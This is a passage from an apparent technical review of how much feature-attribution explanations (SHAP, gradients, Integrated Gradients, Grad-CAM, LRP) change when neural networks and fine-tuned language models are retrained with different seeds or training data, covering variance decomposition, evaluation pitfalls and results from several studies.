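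$$\sigma^2_{\text{observed}} = \sigma^2_{\text{networks}} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}{R}.$$

Suppose the observed variance across networks is 0.10 with one measurement per network, and repeated measurements of one fixed network have a variance of 0.02. The remaining 0.08 comes from differences between the networks. Averaging four measurements per network would lower the observed variance to 0.085, but no number of repeats could bring it below 0.08. The noise may be larger on some networks than on others, so it is safer to estimate it from several networks.

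Flip rates don't add up the way variances do. Let $a_{mr}$ now be the gap between the scores of features A and B, with an average of 0.3 and the same variances as before. If the gap follows a normal distribution, B comes out ahead in 17.1% of runs. Without estimator noise, the figure would be 14.4%. On a fixed network whose true gap is 0.3, noise alone puts B ahead in 1.7% of repeats, but subtracting this from 17.1% gives 15.4%, not 14.4%. The noise-only rate also depends heavily on which network is held fixed. If its true gap were 0.05, noise would put B ahead in 36% of repeats.

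For rankings, the usual control is to compute the same measure across retrained networks and across repeated measurements of a fixed network, then compare the two results without subtracting one from the other.

### Repeating SHAP on one network

Caraker and colleagues ran this control on a breast-cancer dataset with 30 features, which form 435 pairs. They trained 20 small neural networks and counted a pair as unstable if its flip rate exceeded 10%. Then they ran KernelSHAP 20 times on a single network, using different background samples.

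| What varied | Unstable pairs | Mean flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Background sample of 50 rows, one network | 11% | 3% |
| Background sample of 200 rows, one network | 4% | 2% |
| 20 retrained networks | 87% | 28% |

They conclude that variation between models outweighs KernelSHAP noise by about 8 to 1, but this is a ratio of the numbers of pairs above a threshold, and the ratio of the variances may differ. The control is also weak evidence about any single pair, because it repeated the measurement on only one network. Two measurements of tumour size, "worst perimeter" and "worst area", changed order in 40% of the retrained networks and in none of the repeats, but the gap between them may have been unusually wide in the network used for the repeats. This matters less for the totals, which cover 435 pairs, and KernelSHAP noise can hardly account for most of the 87%.

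Some of the variation between seeds may come from the data, because the general setup also gave each seed its own split into training and test data. A global score is an average over the test set, so a new test set can change the score even if the model stays the same.

Caraker and colleagues checked this with boosted trees, whose SHAP values can be calculated exactly. When the split varied with the seed, 37% of pairs were unstable. When they trained 50 models on the same rows and scored them all on the same test set, 23% were unstable. They attribute about 63% of the instability (102 of 162 unstable pairs) to the models and the rest to the test set. But the second condition also fixed the training rows, so the drop from 37% to 23% combines the effects of the training rows and the test set. Scoring the same 50 models on several test sets would isolate the effect of the test set. The 23% is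 easier to interpret, because only the random choices made during tree-building could have produced it.

### Separate seeds for the model and for SHAP

Estimator noise can be as large a problem as changes in the network, or larger. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) use one seed to train the model and another to draw SHAP's background sample. They hold one seed fixed, vary the other over five runs, and compare every pair of runs on every test input. They test two kinds of neural network and three kinds of tree-based model.

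On two small datasets, German Credit (988 loan applicants) and Diabetes (392 patients), retraining generally changed the explanations more than drawing a new background sample did. On two datasets of about 45,000 people each, ACS Income and Give Me Some Credit, drawing a new background sample had the larger effect. A plausible reason is that more training data constrain the model more, while the background sample always has 100 rows. But the four datasets differ in many other ways, so we can't conclude from them that size is the cause.

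With the network fixed, two SHAP runs gave different top features in 42.9% of comparisons on Give Me Some Credit, but in only 4.4% on German Credit. If someone retrains a network on Give Me Some Credit and draws a new background, a new top feature does not by itself show that the network has changed.

Averages can also hide individual cases where the rankings vary widely. A network gave one German Credit applicant a 0.94 probability of being a bad credit risk. Over five SHAP runs on that same network, the applicant's credit history ranked anywhere from third to eleventh, and no feature made the top three more than three times. This applicant is unusual; for the median applicant, three features made the top three in at least four of the five runs.

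The two sources are not quite fully separated on German Credit. With 8 or 10 features, KernelSHAP can evaluate all 256 or 1,024 combinations. German Credit has 16 features and therefore 65,536 combinations, of which Hwang and colleagues' setup evaluated at most 1,024. The background seed does not necessarily control which combinations are evaluated, so their selection can add some noise to the comparison.

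Hwang and colleagues use the same background for every network when they vary the model seed, which also changes what the variance measures. A shared background removes the estimator noise that shifts all networks' scores equally, but not the noise that affects each network differently. If the noise variance of 0.02 in the earlier example consists of 0.015 that is common to all networks and 0.005 that is not, the observed variance with one shared background will be 0.085. Separating the two kinds of noise from the real differences between networks would require scoring every network with each of several backgrounds. Because they vary one seed at a time, their results show which source causes more disagreement but not how much of the total comes from each.

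### Inputs on which the networks disagree

If one network classifies a photograph as a cat and the other as a dog, one attribution scores the evidence for "cat" and the other the evidence for "dog". The two may well differ even if both networks processed the image in much the same way. Apicella and colleagues therefore compare attributions only where both networks predict the same class.

This excludes images on which retraining changed the decision, and attributions may well differ more there than elsewhere. On CIFAR-10 their networks are about 86% accurate, so any two are both right on at least 72% of the images, and a pairwise comparison excludes at most 28%. Requiring every network in the Rashomon set to agree would exclude up to about half.

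Restricting the analysis to inputs that the networks assign to the same class can also distort comparisons between training conditions. If varying the initial weights causes more disagreement about classes than varying the data order, more of the difficult inputs drop out of the initial-weights comparison, and the initial weights may seem to matter less than they do.

In extreme cases, keeping only the inputs whose prediction stays the same leaves almost nothing to compare. The *Feature Attribution Stability Suite* applies this rule to fixed networks, making a small change to each image. For one network on CIFAR-10, Grad-CAM scored 0.70 for stability under JPEG compression and 0.45 under rotation. But fewer than 0.1% of images kept their prediction under compression, compared with 37% under rotation, so the higher score is very weak evidence of stability under compression in general. A retraining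 study should likewise report what share of inputs it compared.

An alternative is to compute both networks' attributions for the same class, such as the correct one, whatever the networks predict. This keeps every input, but it mixes changes in the decision with changes in the evidence for a decision that stayed the same. Using both approaches would show whether excluding inputs changes the conclusion.

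### Methods that are stable for the wrong reason

The opposite error is to mistake agreement produced by the attribution method for agreement between the networks. In the experiment described earlier, guided backpropagation gave much the same maps with random weights, so its maps would look stable however much the networks differed.

That experiment was one of the randomisation tests Adebayo and colleagues designed in 2018 to detect such methods. Another test is to train the network on shuffled labels. If the map stays much the same, it can't be showing what the network learned from the real labels.

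Passing the test is only a minimum requirement, since a method that returned pure noise would also pass by giving a new map every time. A method can still be useful if some similarity between its maps remains. With a black baseline, for example, Integrated Gradients gives dark pixels a score close to zero whatever the weights are. Two maps of the same photograph can therefore look alike for reasons unrelated to training.

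This suggests comparing the overlap between retrained networks not only with chance, but also with the overlap between a trained network and one with random weights. Suppose two trained networks have a top-k overlap of 60%, and chance would give 10%. If a trained network and one with random weights already overlap by 50%, most of the agreement comes from the image, the architecture or the method, and little of it from what the two networks learned.

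The background sample can cause the same error. K-Means, a popular shortcut, replaces the background with a few points that summarise the training data. These points hardly change from one draw to the next, so the SHAP values hardly change either. Hwang and colleagues compared these SHAP values with values computed from the full training set on Diabetes and Give Me Some Credit. Although the K-Means values varied less between runs than those from other sampling methods, in many cases they were further from the full-training-set values. K-Means makes $\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}$ small by estimating a different quantity, and repeating the measurement can't reveal the resulting error because it is the same every time.

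### What removing features and retraining can show

One way to test an attribution is to blank out the top-ranked pixels and see whether the network's accuracy falls. However, the network was not trained on images with holes in them, so its accuracy may fall because the images look strange, whichever pixels are missing. In 2019, Hooker and colleagues proposed remove-and-retrain (ROAR), which removes the top-ranked pixels from every image in the dataset and trains a new network on what remains. The lower the new network's accuracy, the better the attribution is supposed to be. By this standard, many popular methods did no better than removing pixels at random.

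Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, argue that the test is too strict because it checks whether the attribution found all the task-relevant information in the data, whereas an attribution is supposed to find what one particular network used.

In the two-copy example, where $x_1 = x_2$, a correct attribution for the network with weights (1, 0) gives $x_1$ all the credit. A new network trained without $x_1$ can learn to use $x_2$ and predict just as well. Accuracy then doesn't fall, so the correct attribution gets the worst possible result.

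Cai and colleagues identify a second source of leftover information. Some pixels have large negative scores because they support another class more strongly than the predicted one. ROAR removes the highest-scoring pixels first, so it leaves these in place, although they can reveal a lot about the object. A pixel can also get a negative score while supporting the right class. The network's final step turns raw class scores into probabilities that sum to 1, so a pixel that raises the right class's raw score a little and other classes' raw scores a lot will lower the right class's probability.

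One solution is to rank pixels by the absolute value of their scores, but redundant features remain a problem. Cai and colleagues prefer to reverse the test by keeping the top-ranked pixels and removing the others. If the attribution is good, the new network should have high accuracy. They also propose a version that retrains only the final layer of the original network, so the other layers stay as they were when the attribution was computed. With a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training epochs, this version is about 100 times faster than full retraining.

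They tried these tests on three image datasets, removing 90% of the pixels. Plain gradients, smoothed gradients and Integrated Gradients all did worse than random removal under ROAR. Integrated Gradients was the best of the three on one dataset and the worst on another. When they kept the top pixels instead, it was the best on all three datasets.

They count this consistency in favour of the new tests, because theory had led them to expect Integrated Gradients to do best. That argument is partly circular, since the purpose of a test is to find out which method is better. Their tests also replace removed pixels with the same baseline value that Integrated Gradients uses, which may give it an advantage. The result did not hold on a Swin transformer, a network for classifying photographs, where Integrated Gradients did little better than random.

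None of these tests determines whether two runs' attributions differ because the networks differ. A more direct check is to test both runs' attributions on each network. This means replacing the top features from run 1 with neutral values, separately doing the same with those from run 2, and recording how far each replacement moves the network's output. If each network reacts more strongly to its own top features, the attributions reflect a real difference between the networks. In the two-copy example, changing $x_1$ alone moves the output of the (1, 0) network but not that of the (0, 1) network. The check involves no retraining, so the objection about unfamiliar inputs still applies, but it applies to both feature sets on the same network.

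### How many runs are needed?

Pairs that share a run are not independent, so the uncertainty of the average agreement has to be computed over runs rather than pairs. Suppose nine of ten runs agree with each other at 0.7, and the tenth agrees with each of them at 0.3. The mean over all pairs is 0.62. Treating the pairs as independent gives a standard error of 0.024, while leaving out one run at a time and recomputing the mean (the jackknife) gives 0.080. The larger figure is more realistic because the result depends heavily on whether the experiment included the odd run.

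A bootstrap also works if it draws whole runs with replacement and recomputes the mean each time. It should skip any pair of copies of the same run, because a run always agrees perfectly with itself. Adding test images doesn't solve the problem, because testing ten networks on 10,000 images still gives a sample of only ten networks. The error bars that Apicella and colleagues plot for attribution overlap are standard deviations over all combinations of network pair and image. They describe how much the overlap varies and can't be read as the uncertainty of the average.

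Apicella and colleagues trained 100 networks per condition. They chose this number after checking how the size of the pool affected one of their results, the share of networks within the accuracy tolerance. They drew 500 bootstrap samples for each configuration.

| Networks in the pool | Median bootstrap standard deviation |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.097 |
| 20 | 0.074 |
| 30 | 0.062 |
| 50 | 0.046 |
| 75 | 0.038 |
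| 100 | 0.032 |

The uncertainty is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the pool size, so halving it takes about four times as many networks. These figures are for the size of the Rashomon set, and measuring attribution agreement may take more or fewer runs. Apicella and colleagues warn that 100 networks may not be enough for other datasets or measures.

For flip rates, the chance of detecting an unstable pair can be calculated in advance. With 20 runs, an observed flip rate above 10% means that at least three runs rank the pair in the less common order. Caraker and colleagues calculate that this happens in only 32% of such experiments when the true flip rate is 10%, in 79% when it is 20%, and in 97% when it is 30%. So 20 runs will find most of the badly unstable pairs but miss many borderline ones. The calculation is ordinary binomial probability, so it applies equally to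 neural networks and to the boosted trees for which they did it.

For a fixed number of attribution runs, using a different network for each run gives a more precise average score than repeating runs on fewer networks. With the variances from the first example and 20 KernelSHAP runs in total, the variance of the average score over networks is 0.10/20 = 0.005 if each run uses a different network, and 0.085/5 = 0.017 if five networks get four runs each. It is sensible to train as many networks as resources allow and repeat the attribution on just enough of them to estimate the noise. On large datasets, the attribution can also take a lot of computation. One KernelSHAP run over the 9,000 test inputs of Give Me Some Credit took Hwang and colleagues about 24 hours on a data-centre graphics processor.

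## How much do the important inputs change when only the training randomness changes?

Some of the earliest measurements come from small text classifiers. For *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed*, Madhyastha and Jain (2019) trained convolutional and recurrent networks with ten seeds on each of seven datasets, including film reviews, news articles, tweets about drug side effects and hospital notes. On average, 40–60% of the most important words differed between seeds. In one example, two sentiment classifiers both gave the correct answer with high confidence but put their attention weights on completely different words.

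Madhyastha and Jain compared the top 20% of words in each text by Jaccard distance, which is 1 minus the Jaccard similarity. If the 40–60% average is such a distance, models trained with two different seeds typically share 57–75% of their top words, which is more than the average suggests. Chance would give 20%.

Most of their scores were attention weights, which can change without much effect on the prediction. But gradients and LIME showed a similar pattern on the datasets where they tried these, and attention was still unstable when they repeated part of the experiment with 100 seeds. The effect varied greatly between datasets. It was large for hospital notes about diabetes, which average 1,858 words, and small for film-review sentences, which average 19. Length may not be the reason, because the accuracy of the convolutional networks also varied more between seeds on the diabetes notes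 (a standard deviation of 2.3 percentage points, against 1.0), so some of the disagreement there could come from comparing better networks with worse ones.

*On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers* (2021) compares two text classifiers with the same architecture, data and learning schedule but different initial weights, on inputs where they make the same prediction. Their attributions still rank the words differently.

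### Telling two networks apart by their explanations

In 2022, Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed, in *Agree to Disagree*, measured stability without ranking any features. They fitted a logistic regression that takes one explanation as input and predicts which of two networks it came from. If its accuracy $M$ is 0.5, it does no better than a coin toss, and the two sets of explanations count as fully consistent. Over $\alpha$ pairs of networks, the consistency is

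$$C = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha}\sum_{(a,b)} 2\,|M_{ab} - 0.5|.$$

For a single pair with $M = 0.975$, this gives $C = 0.05$. Four convolutional networks trained with different seeds on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, had accuracies close to 0.975.

Watson and colleagues' main result is a consistency of about 33% for deep networks and 94% for kernel methods, but the two numbers come from different data. The 33% is for DenseNet-121 networks that detect fluid in the lungs on chest X-rays, and is based on six comparisons. The 94% is for a support vector machine (SVM), a kernel method, on MNIST.

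| Model | Data | Attribution | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | MNIST | SHAP | 0.07 |
| ResNet18 | MNIST | SHAP | 0 |
| Ensemble of ten ResNets | MNIST | SHAP | 0.22 |
| SVM | MNIST | SHAP | 0.94 |
| DenseNet-121 | Chest X-rays | SHAP | 0.33 |
| DenseNet-121 | Chest X-rays | Integrated Gradients | 0.17 |

On the same digits, then, the gap between single networks and the SVM is even wider than the main result suggests. The SVM's high score is expected because its training problem is convex, so runs that converge end at practically the same function, whatever the order of the examples. The score mainly confirms that the measure gives a high value when retraining hardly changes the model.

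Consistency reflects how hard it is for the regression to tell two networks apart, so a consistency of 33% does not mean that they share a third of their important features. One small but systematic difference is enough for the regression to separate them. Suppose two networks give identical scores to 783 of the 784 pixels in every digit, while the last pixel scores about 0.10 in one network and 0.15 in the other, with a standard deviation of 0.01 between images. A cutoff at 0.125 then identifies the right network 99.4% of the time, so the consistency is about 1%, although the top-k overlap may be 100%. Similarly, if one network's scores are all twice as large as the other's, every ranking stays the same, but the regression may still detect the difference.

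The measure can also miss real disagreement. In the earlier example, two runs rely on features A and B for opposite halves of the data. You can't tell from an explanation alone which run produced it, so the consistency is 1.

Watson and colleagues checked whether the attribution methods caused the low scores. They found only weak correlations between consistency and two measures of explanation quality, and concluded that the networks themselves differ. A stronger reason to accept this conclusion is that ordinary estimator noise raises the consistency score by making the regression's task harder. Noise could lower the score only if it shifted all of one network's explanations in the same direction, which might happen if each network had a separate background sample. Integrated Gradients, which involves no sampling if the baseline is fixed, gave even lower scores than SHAP on the X-rays.

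In some of the MNIST comparisons, Watson and colleagues varied the dropout rate, a training setting, as well as the seed. The 33% for X-rays comes from runs that differed only in their seeds.

### How large is the noise in image attributions?

In 2023, Woerl and colleagues compared the part of an image attribution that stays the same across seeds with the part that changes. They trained 30 networks of each architecture on CIFAR-10 and on Imagenette, which contains ten classes of larger photographs. For each validation image, they computed the average attribution map $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$ of every pixel's score across the networks. The signal-to-noise ratio is

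$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{\lVert\mu\rVert}{\lVert\sigma\rVert}, \qquad \lVert v\rVert = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i v_i^2},$$

where the sum is over pixels. At a ratio of 1, a single network's map typically differs from the average by as much as the whole strength of the average map.

For input gradients, the mean signal-to-noise ratio was between 0.44 and 0.59, depending on the dataset and architecture, so the noise was about twice as strong as the signal. The networks had similar accuracy, with validation accuracies of 87.4–89.1% for the ResNet18 networks on Imagenette.

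The ratio can be converted into an approximate similarity between two single maps. If the networks vary independently around the average, the expected cosine similarity is about

$$\frac{\mathrm{SNR}^2}{1 + \mathrm{SNR}^2},$$

or 0.16 to 0.26 for these gradients. A researcher who trains one network and looks at its gradient map should thus expect the next network's map to resemble it only slightly.

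Other attribution methods usually had higher ratios, but SHAP's were lower. The table gives the range over three architectures and both datasets. DeepLIFT scores features by comparing the network's activations with those for a reference input.

| Attribution method | Lowest SNR | Highest SNR |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| Input gradient | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.58 | 0.74 |
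| SmoothGrad | 0.47 | 0.88 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.45 | 0.98 |
| LIME | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Grad-CAM, intermediate layer | 0.61 | 1.25 |
| Grad-CAM, top layer | 0.82 | 3.17 |

Even pure noise with a mean of zero would give a ratio of about $1/\sqrt{30} = 0.18$, because averaging 30 random maps doesn't cancel them out completely. SHAP's lowest value, 0.25, is not far above this chance level.

Grad-CAM has a different chance level because its scores are normally never negative, so random maps can't cancel out. If every network gave each pixel an independent random score, spread evenly between 0 and 1, the ratio would be 1.73, even though the maps contained no information about location. Real Grad-CAM maps have a different distribution, so 1.73 is only an illustration, but it shows that a ratio above 1 means less for Grad-CAM than for gradients.

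Woerl and colleagues suggest that a method which closely follows the features a network uses may also reveal more of the influence of the network's initial weights, so they don't conclude that SHAP is a bad method. Some of the noise in LIME's scores may not come from retraining, because LIME gives slightly different scores each time it runs on the same network.

A low ratio could come from fine speckle that no viewer would interpret as a different explanation, so Woerl and colleagues also inspected maps by eye. In one photograph of a golf ball, two networks highlighted areas that hardly overlapped. They selected such examples for their variability, so the pictures show that large changes happen but not how often.

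The architecture also affects the noise. On Fashion-MNIST, Woerl and colleagues trained 20 networks for each combination of depth (one to four convolutional layers) and width (4 to 128 filters), with and without nonlinear components. Wider networks had more stable gradients. The ratio grew roughly with the square root of the width, so doubling the ratio would take about four times as many filters. Deeper networks had less stable gradients, and adding nonlinear activations or max-pooling lowered the ratio sharply. The simplest linear models were the most stable by a large margin. Replacing batch normalisation with instance normalisation in a ResNet18 changed the ratio only from 0.694 to 0.702.

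### Which source of randomness matters most?

In another experiment, Woerl and colleagues gave every ResNet18 the same initial weights, so the networks differed only in the random choices made during training. The average ratio rose from 0.694 to 0.830. The parts of the images that the networks highlighted were more similar than before, but they still differed.

The rise looks like a 20% improvement, but it overstates the role of the initial weights. When all runs start from the same weights, whatever those weights contribute appears in every map and counts as signal. If the initial weights account for a share $w$ of the variance in the maps, fixing them changes the squared ratio from $\mathrm{SNR}^2$ to

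$$\frac{\mathrm{SNR}^2 + w}{1 - w}.$$

The two reported values fit $w \approx 0.12$. This is a rough estimate because both values are averages over many images, but it suggests that the initial weights alone explain only about an eighth of the variance. The rest comes from random choices during training, or from their interaction with the initial weights.

Apicella and colleagues studied initial weights, data order and dropout separately, on a much larger scale. They used three tabular datasets and two image datasets:

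- ISOLET, with 617 acoustic features of spoken letters
- Optical Recognition of Handwritten Digits, with 64 features
- Waveform, with 21 features
- Fashion-MNIST
- CIFAR-10

For each dataset, they trained one pool of 100 networks per source and a fourth pool in which all three sources varied. They repeated this for four batch sizes, for a total of 8,000 networks. They compared the top features according to gradients, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and layer-wise relevance propagation.

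Changing the initial weights generally reduced the overlap more than changing the data order or the dropout masks. Varying all three together also tended to give low overlap. The pattern was clearest on the tabular data and weaker on the images, and the trends were consistent across all four attribution methods. Three of the methods depend only on the function a network computes, so the result can't come from networks that have different weights but compute the same function.

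This agrees with Woerl and colleagues' estimate, from ResNet18 networks, that initial weights play a modest part in image attributions. But Apicella and colleagues point out that their experiment can't separate the effect of the data from that of the architecture. They trained fully connected networks with two hidden layers on the tables and a convolutional ResNet-20 on the images, so the networks trained on images may have been less sensitive to their starting point because of their architecture.

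Differences in learning rate and dataset size could also matter. The learning rate was 0.001 for the tables and 0.1 for the images, and the image datasets had about ten times as many examples. A network that takes fewer and smaller steps may stay closer to its initial weights, which would then have more influence on the result. Training both architectures on the same data with the same learning rate would help distinguish these explanations.

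The comparison also depends on one starting point. Apicella and colleagues set the seed to 0 for any source of randomness they held fixed, so within each dataset, the networks that varied in data order or dropout all began from the same initial weights. Repeating the experiment from several starting points would show whether some lead to more varied attributions than others.

On the image datasets, the overlap hardly changed as the accuracy tolerance rose from 0.1 to 3 percentage points, so small differences in accuracy are unlikely to explain the disagreement there.

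### Language models fine-tuned with different seeds

Every fine-tuning run starts from the same pretrained language model, so the seed controls only the order of the examples, the dropout masks and the initial weights of a small classification layer on top. We might therefore expect fine-tuning to give more stable explanations than training from scratch.

The important inputs can still change a lot between seeds. *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models* (Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned CamemBERT, a French language model, to distinguish opinion pieces from news reports. Different seeds produced similar accuracy but variable explanations. A simpler model that used hand-chosen linguistic features had stable explanations but was less accurate.

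Bogaert, Descampe and Standaert measured the variation on the same task in *Consolidating Explanation Stability Metrics* (2025). They trained 200 models and kept the 100 most accurate, whose accuracies did not differ significantly. They analysed only texts that all 100 models put in the same class, and scored the words by layer-wise relevance propagation. They measured stability as the average correlation between a model's explanation and the mean explanation of other models.

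Correlating one model's explanation with the mean of many others gives higher values than correlating the explanations of two models, because averaging removes most of the noise. If explanations from two models correlate at $r$ on average, one model's explanation correlates with the mean at about $\sqrt{r}$. A score of 0.7 against the mean therefore corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5 between two models.

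Bogaert and colleagues also compared full fine-tuning with training only the classification layer while the pretrained part stayed frozen. For one 51-word text, they took the seven highest-scoring words from each model. Only ten different words appeared in the top seven across the 100 frozen models, while most of the words in the text appeared there at least once across the fully fine-tuned models. Most of the instability on this text thus comes from changes inside the pretrained part of the model.

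It is less certain that the fully fine-tuned models compute different functions, because layer-wise relevance propagation can give different attributions for two networks that compute the same function. Repeating the comparison with Integrated Gradients would show whether this limitation affects the result.

How much explanations vary also depends on what the model has to learn. Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, built a task in which a single word determined the answer. They took 10,000 ten-word sentences and put the name "John" in the sentences of one class and "James" in those of the other. They fine-tuned 200 copies of RoBERTa, an English language model, and compared the explanations from 100 copies that reached 100% test accuracy. The explanations were almost perfectly stable and gave high scores only to the name. Shuffling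 the words of every sentence reduced the stability slightly.

They then replaced "James" with a random word. The models could still classify every sentence correctly by checking whether it contained "John". Explanations for sentences with "John" remained stable, but for sentences without it, the correlation with the mean fell to about 0.7.

This drop could occur even if all the networks had learned the same rule. In the second class, the evidence is the absence of a name, so a method that scores only the words present can't highlight it. The remaining agreement may not reflect evidence for the class either, since the highest average scores tended to go to words at the beginning and end of the sentence and around the replaced word.

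Loncour and colleagues found a larger difference between two real tasks. Explanations were more stable for distinguishing astrophysics abstracts from mathematics abstracts than for distinguishing French news from opinion. They suggest that the abstracts contain more words that individually indicate the right category, whereas recognising an opinion piece depends more on how words relate to each other. This is plausible, and the models were also more accurate on the abstracts (99.8% against about 96%). But the tasks also differed in language, pretrained model and text length, so vocabulary may not be the only cause.

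People who agree on a text's class can also give different reasons, so human explanations offer another point of comparison. Bogaert, Escouflaire and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Variability in Text Classification*, asked 42 French speakers to classify short newspaper excerpts and highlight the words that led to their decision. They compared the highlights for ten excerpts with explanations from 100 fine-tuned CamemBERT models.

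The models' explanations were not systematically more variable than the human ones. People agreed more about the most important words, while the models agreed more across all words. People were also more consistent on opinion pieces, and the models were more consistent on news. All ten excerpts came from a set that 26 students had classified unanimously, so the comparison may not hold for ambiguous texts.

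Human disagreement suggests that a text can contain several adequate sets of clues, so complete agreement between seeds may be too strict a standard. Variation between models can still cause problems. People expect each other to have different reasons, but someone who replaces a model with a retrained copy may expect the reasons for its decisions to stay the same.

### Are regions and sentences more stable than pixels and words?

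Combining pixels into regions should make attributions more stable if the noise is independent across pixels. Suppose each pixel has a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.5. Averaging 16 pixels with the same signal and independent noise raises the ratio to 2. But if a different seed makes the network rely on a dog's legs instead of its head, the scores of all the pixels in a region change together, and averaging them leaves the ratio at 0.5.

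Some of the variation in Woerl and colleagues' maps was background noise, and some appeared to come from networks relying on different features of the same class. Using larger regions can remove much of the noise, but not differences in which features the networks use.

Their Grad-CAM results are consistent with a benefit from coarser maps. The top layer gave a higher ratio than the intermediate one in all six combinations of architecture and dataset. But the top layer also represents more complex features and is closer to the output, so resolution may not be the only reason. They found pairs of networks that could lead a viewer to different interpretations even in the top-layer maps.

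Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, argue that regions are a better unit than pixels. Their method, OSCAR, looks for shortcuts, which are clues that accompany the right answer in the training data but have nothing to do with the task. In one experiment on photographs of faces, they trained three networks:

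- one that predicts hair colour from data in which almost all blond people are women and almost all others are men
- one that predicts hair colour from more balanced data
- one that predicts gender

OSCAR divides each Grad-CAM map into a grid and ranks the regions by their average score. It then takes each region's median rank over the test images to get one ranking per network. If the first network ranks the regions similarly to the gender network, even after accounting for how similar both are to the balanced network, it has probably learned to use gender as a shortcut.

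Achara and colleagues retrained the networks with several seeds and found that these correlations stayed highly stable. The region rankings themselves could still have changed. For example, if all three networks ranked the mouth first with one seed and the hairline first with another, the correlations between them could be the same both times.

Even comparing every run with one fixed network could miss differences between runs, because two rankings that each correlate at 0.9 with a third may correlate with each other at only 0.62. Comparing the rankings from the same network trained with different seeds would measure explanation stability directly.

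Several other parts of the experiment also favour stable results. The faces are roughly aligned, the networks start from pretrained weights, and the median over 1,000 images hides changes that affect only some of them. The Grad-CAM maps are also smooth before OSCAR divides them into regions, because for images of this size the last convolutional layer of a ResNet50 produces a map of only 7 × 7 values, coarser than OSCAR's grid. Achara and colleagues take the stable correlations as support for using regions, but showing that the regions are responsible would require a comparison with pixel-level rankings from the same networks.

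For text, *More Than Words* (2021) tests this more directly by comparing attributions between pairs of networks that differ only in their initial weights. It does this for whole sentences and for single tokens (words or parts of words). The top quarter of sentences was exactly the same for both networks in 53% of cases. With SHAP, sentence attributions were usually more stable than token attributions, though not for every dataset and model. The difference was less consistent with Integrated Gradients.

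The 53% is hard to interpret without knowing how much agreement to expect by chance. In a text of four sentences, the top quarter is a single sentence, so two random rankings would select the same one 25% of the time. In a text of eight sentences, they would select the same two 3.6% of the time. With 100 tokens, they would almost never select the same top quarter. A fair comparison between sentences and tokens should use a measure that corrects for chance, such as Kuncheva's index.

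Sentence scores are also less detailed than word scores. Two networks can both rank the same sentence first while relying on different words in it. Agreement on the top sentence is enough for a reader who wants to know which part of a document to check, but it can't establish that the networks use the same evidence within that sentence.

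## How much do the important inputs change when the training data change?

If a new sample of patients contains different evidence about which genes matter, a network trained on it should rely on different genes, and its attributions should change. But new data also change the weight updates during training, much as a new seed does. This can change the attributions even if the new data contain almost the same information as the old.

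Researchers can change the training data by removing a single example, drawing another random sample from the same population, or adding noise or irrelevant features. The population can also change over time. Some studies change the random seed along with the data, so their results combine the effects of both.

### Removing one example

In *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021) trained hundreds of networks on each of seven datasets and compared the input gradients of many pairs on the same test inputs. Some networks differed only in their random seed, and others only in which training example was left out.

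| Dataset | Top-5 overlap, new seed | Top-5 overlap, one example removed | Spearman's rho, new seed | Spearman's rho, one example removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 0.27 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.59 |
| Seizure | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.57 |
| Warfarin | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Taiwanese Credit | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Adult | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.26 | 0.57 | – | – |
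| Colon | 0.63 | 0.61 | – | – |

Removing a training example changed the attributions less than a new random seed did, except on Colon, a set of microscope images of bowel tissue, where the two effects were about equal. The Colon networks start from pretrained weights, which may be why the seed matters less there.

Removing a single example can still change the important features a lot. On German Credit, networks that were each trained without one example shared only about half of their top five features. One loan applicant out of several hundred can't contain that much information about credit risk, so training must have amplified a tiny difference. Removing an example can also change which examples are batched together, because a program that shuffles by position may move many of the remaining examples to new places in the order.

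As a baseline, Black and colleagues compared the attributions that a single network gave to two randomly chosen inputs. On Seizure, a dataset of brain recordings, the top-5 overlap was 0.14, compared with 0.12 when two networks trained with different seeds were given the same input. Changing the seed therefore changed the top features at least as much as changing the recording did.

These comparisons cover all test inputs, including those that two networks classify differently. This could exaggerate the effect of the seed on German Credit, where 57% of inputs got different predictions from at least two of 24 networks after reseeding, compared with 26% after removing a training example. On the other datasets both figures were below 10%, so changed predictions can explain little of the difference between reseeding and removing an example.

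Black and Fredrikson found a similar sensitivity in predictions. For *Leave-one-out Unfairness* (2021), they removed single training examples after fixing the initial weights and turning off random variation in the graphics processor's calculations. Removing a 39-year-old service worker from census data changed 603 income predictions, including one for a 51-year-old self-employed woman whom the original network had put in the high-income class with 87% confidence. Predictions from linear models changed far less often on most datasets, and mainly for people near the decision boundary.

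### Drawing another sample

When a dataset has few examples and many features, a new sample can easily change which features rank highest. In *RoSHAP*, Xiang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained boosted trees on the Golub data, which contain 7,129 gene-activity measurements for each of 72 leukaemia patients. They split the patients into training and test sets in three different ways. All three models classified their test patients perfectly, but the three genes with the highest SHAP scores differed. The seed was the same each time, so the difference came from how the patients were split, although the change in test patients may have contributed as well as the change in training patients.

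A perfect score is weak evidence with so few patients. If the test set contains 14 of them, a model with a true accuracy of 95% will classify them all correctly about half the time, so the three models may differ in true accuracy.

Xiang and colleagues propose ranking features by how their scores vary over many bootstrap samples. Each run draws examples with replacement, retrains the model, and adds up each feature's absolute SHAP values over the examples that the draw left out. If $P_{0j}$ is the share of runs in which feature $j$ has a total of zero, $m_j$ the median of its nonzero totals, and $s_j$ the standard deviation of its totals, its score is

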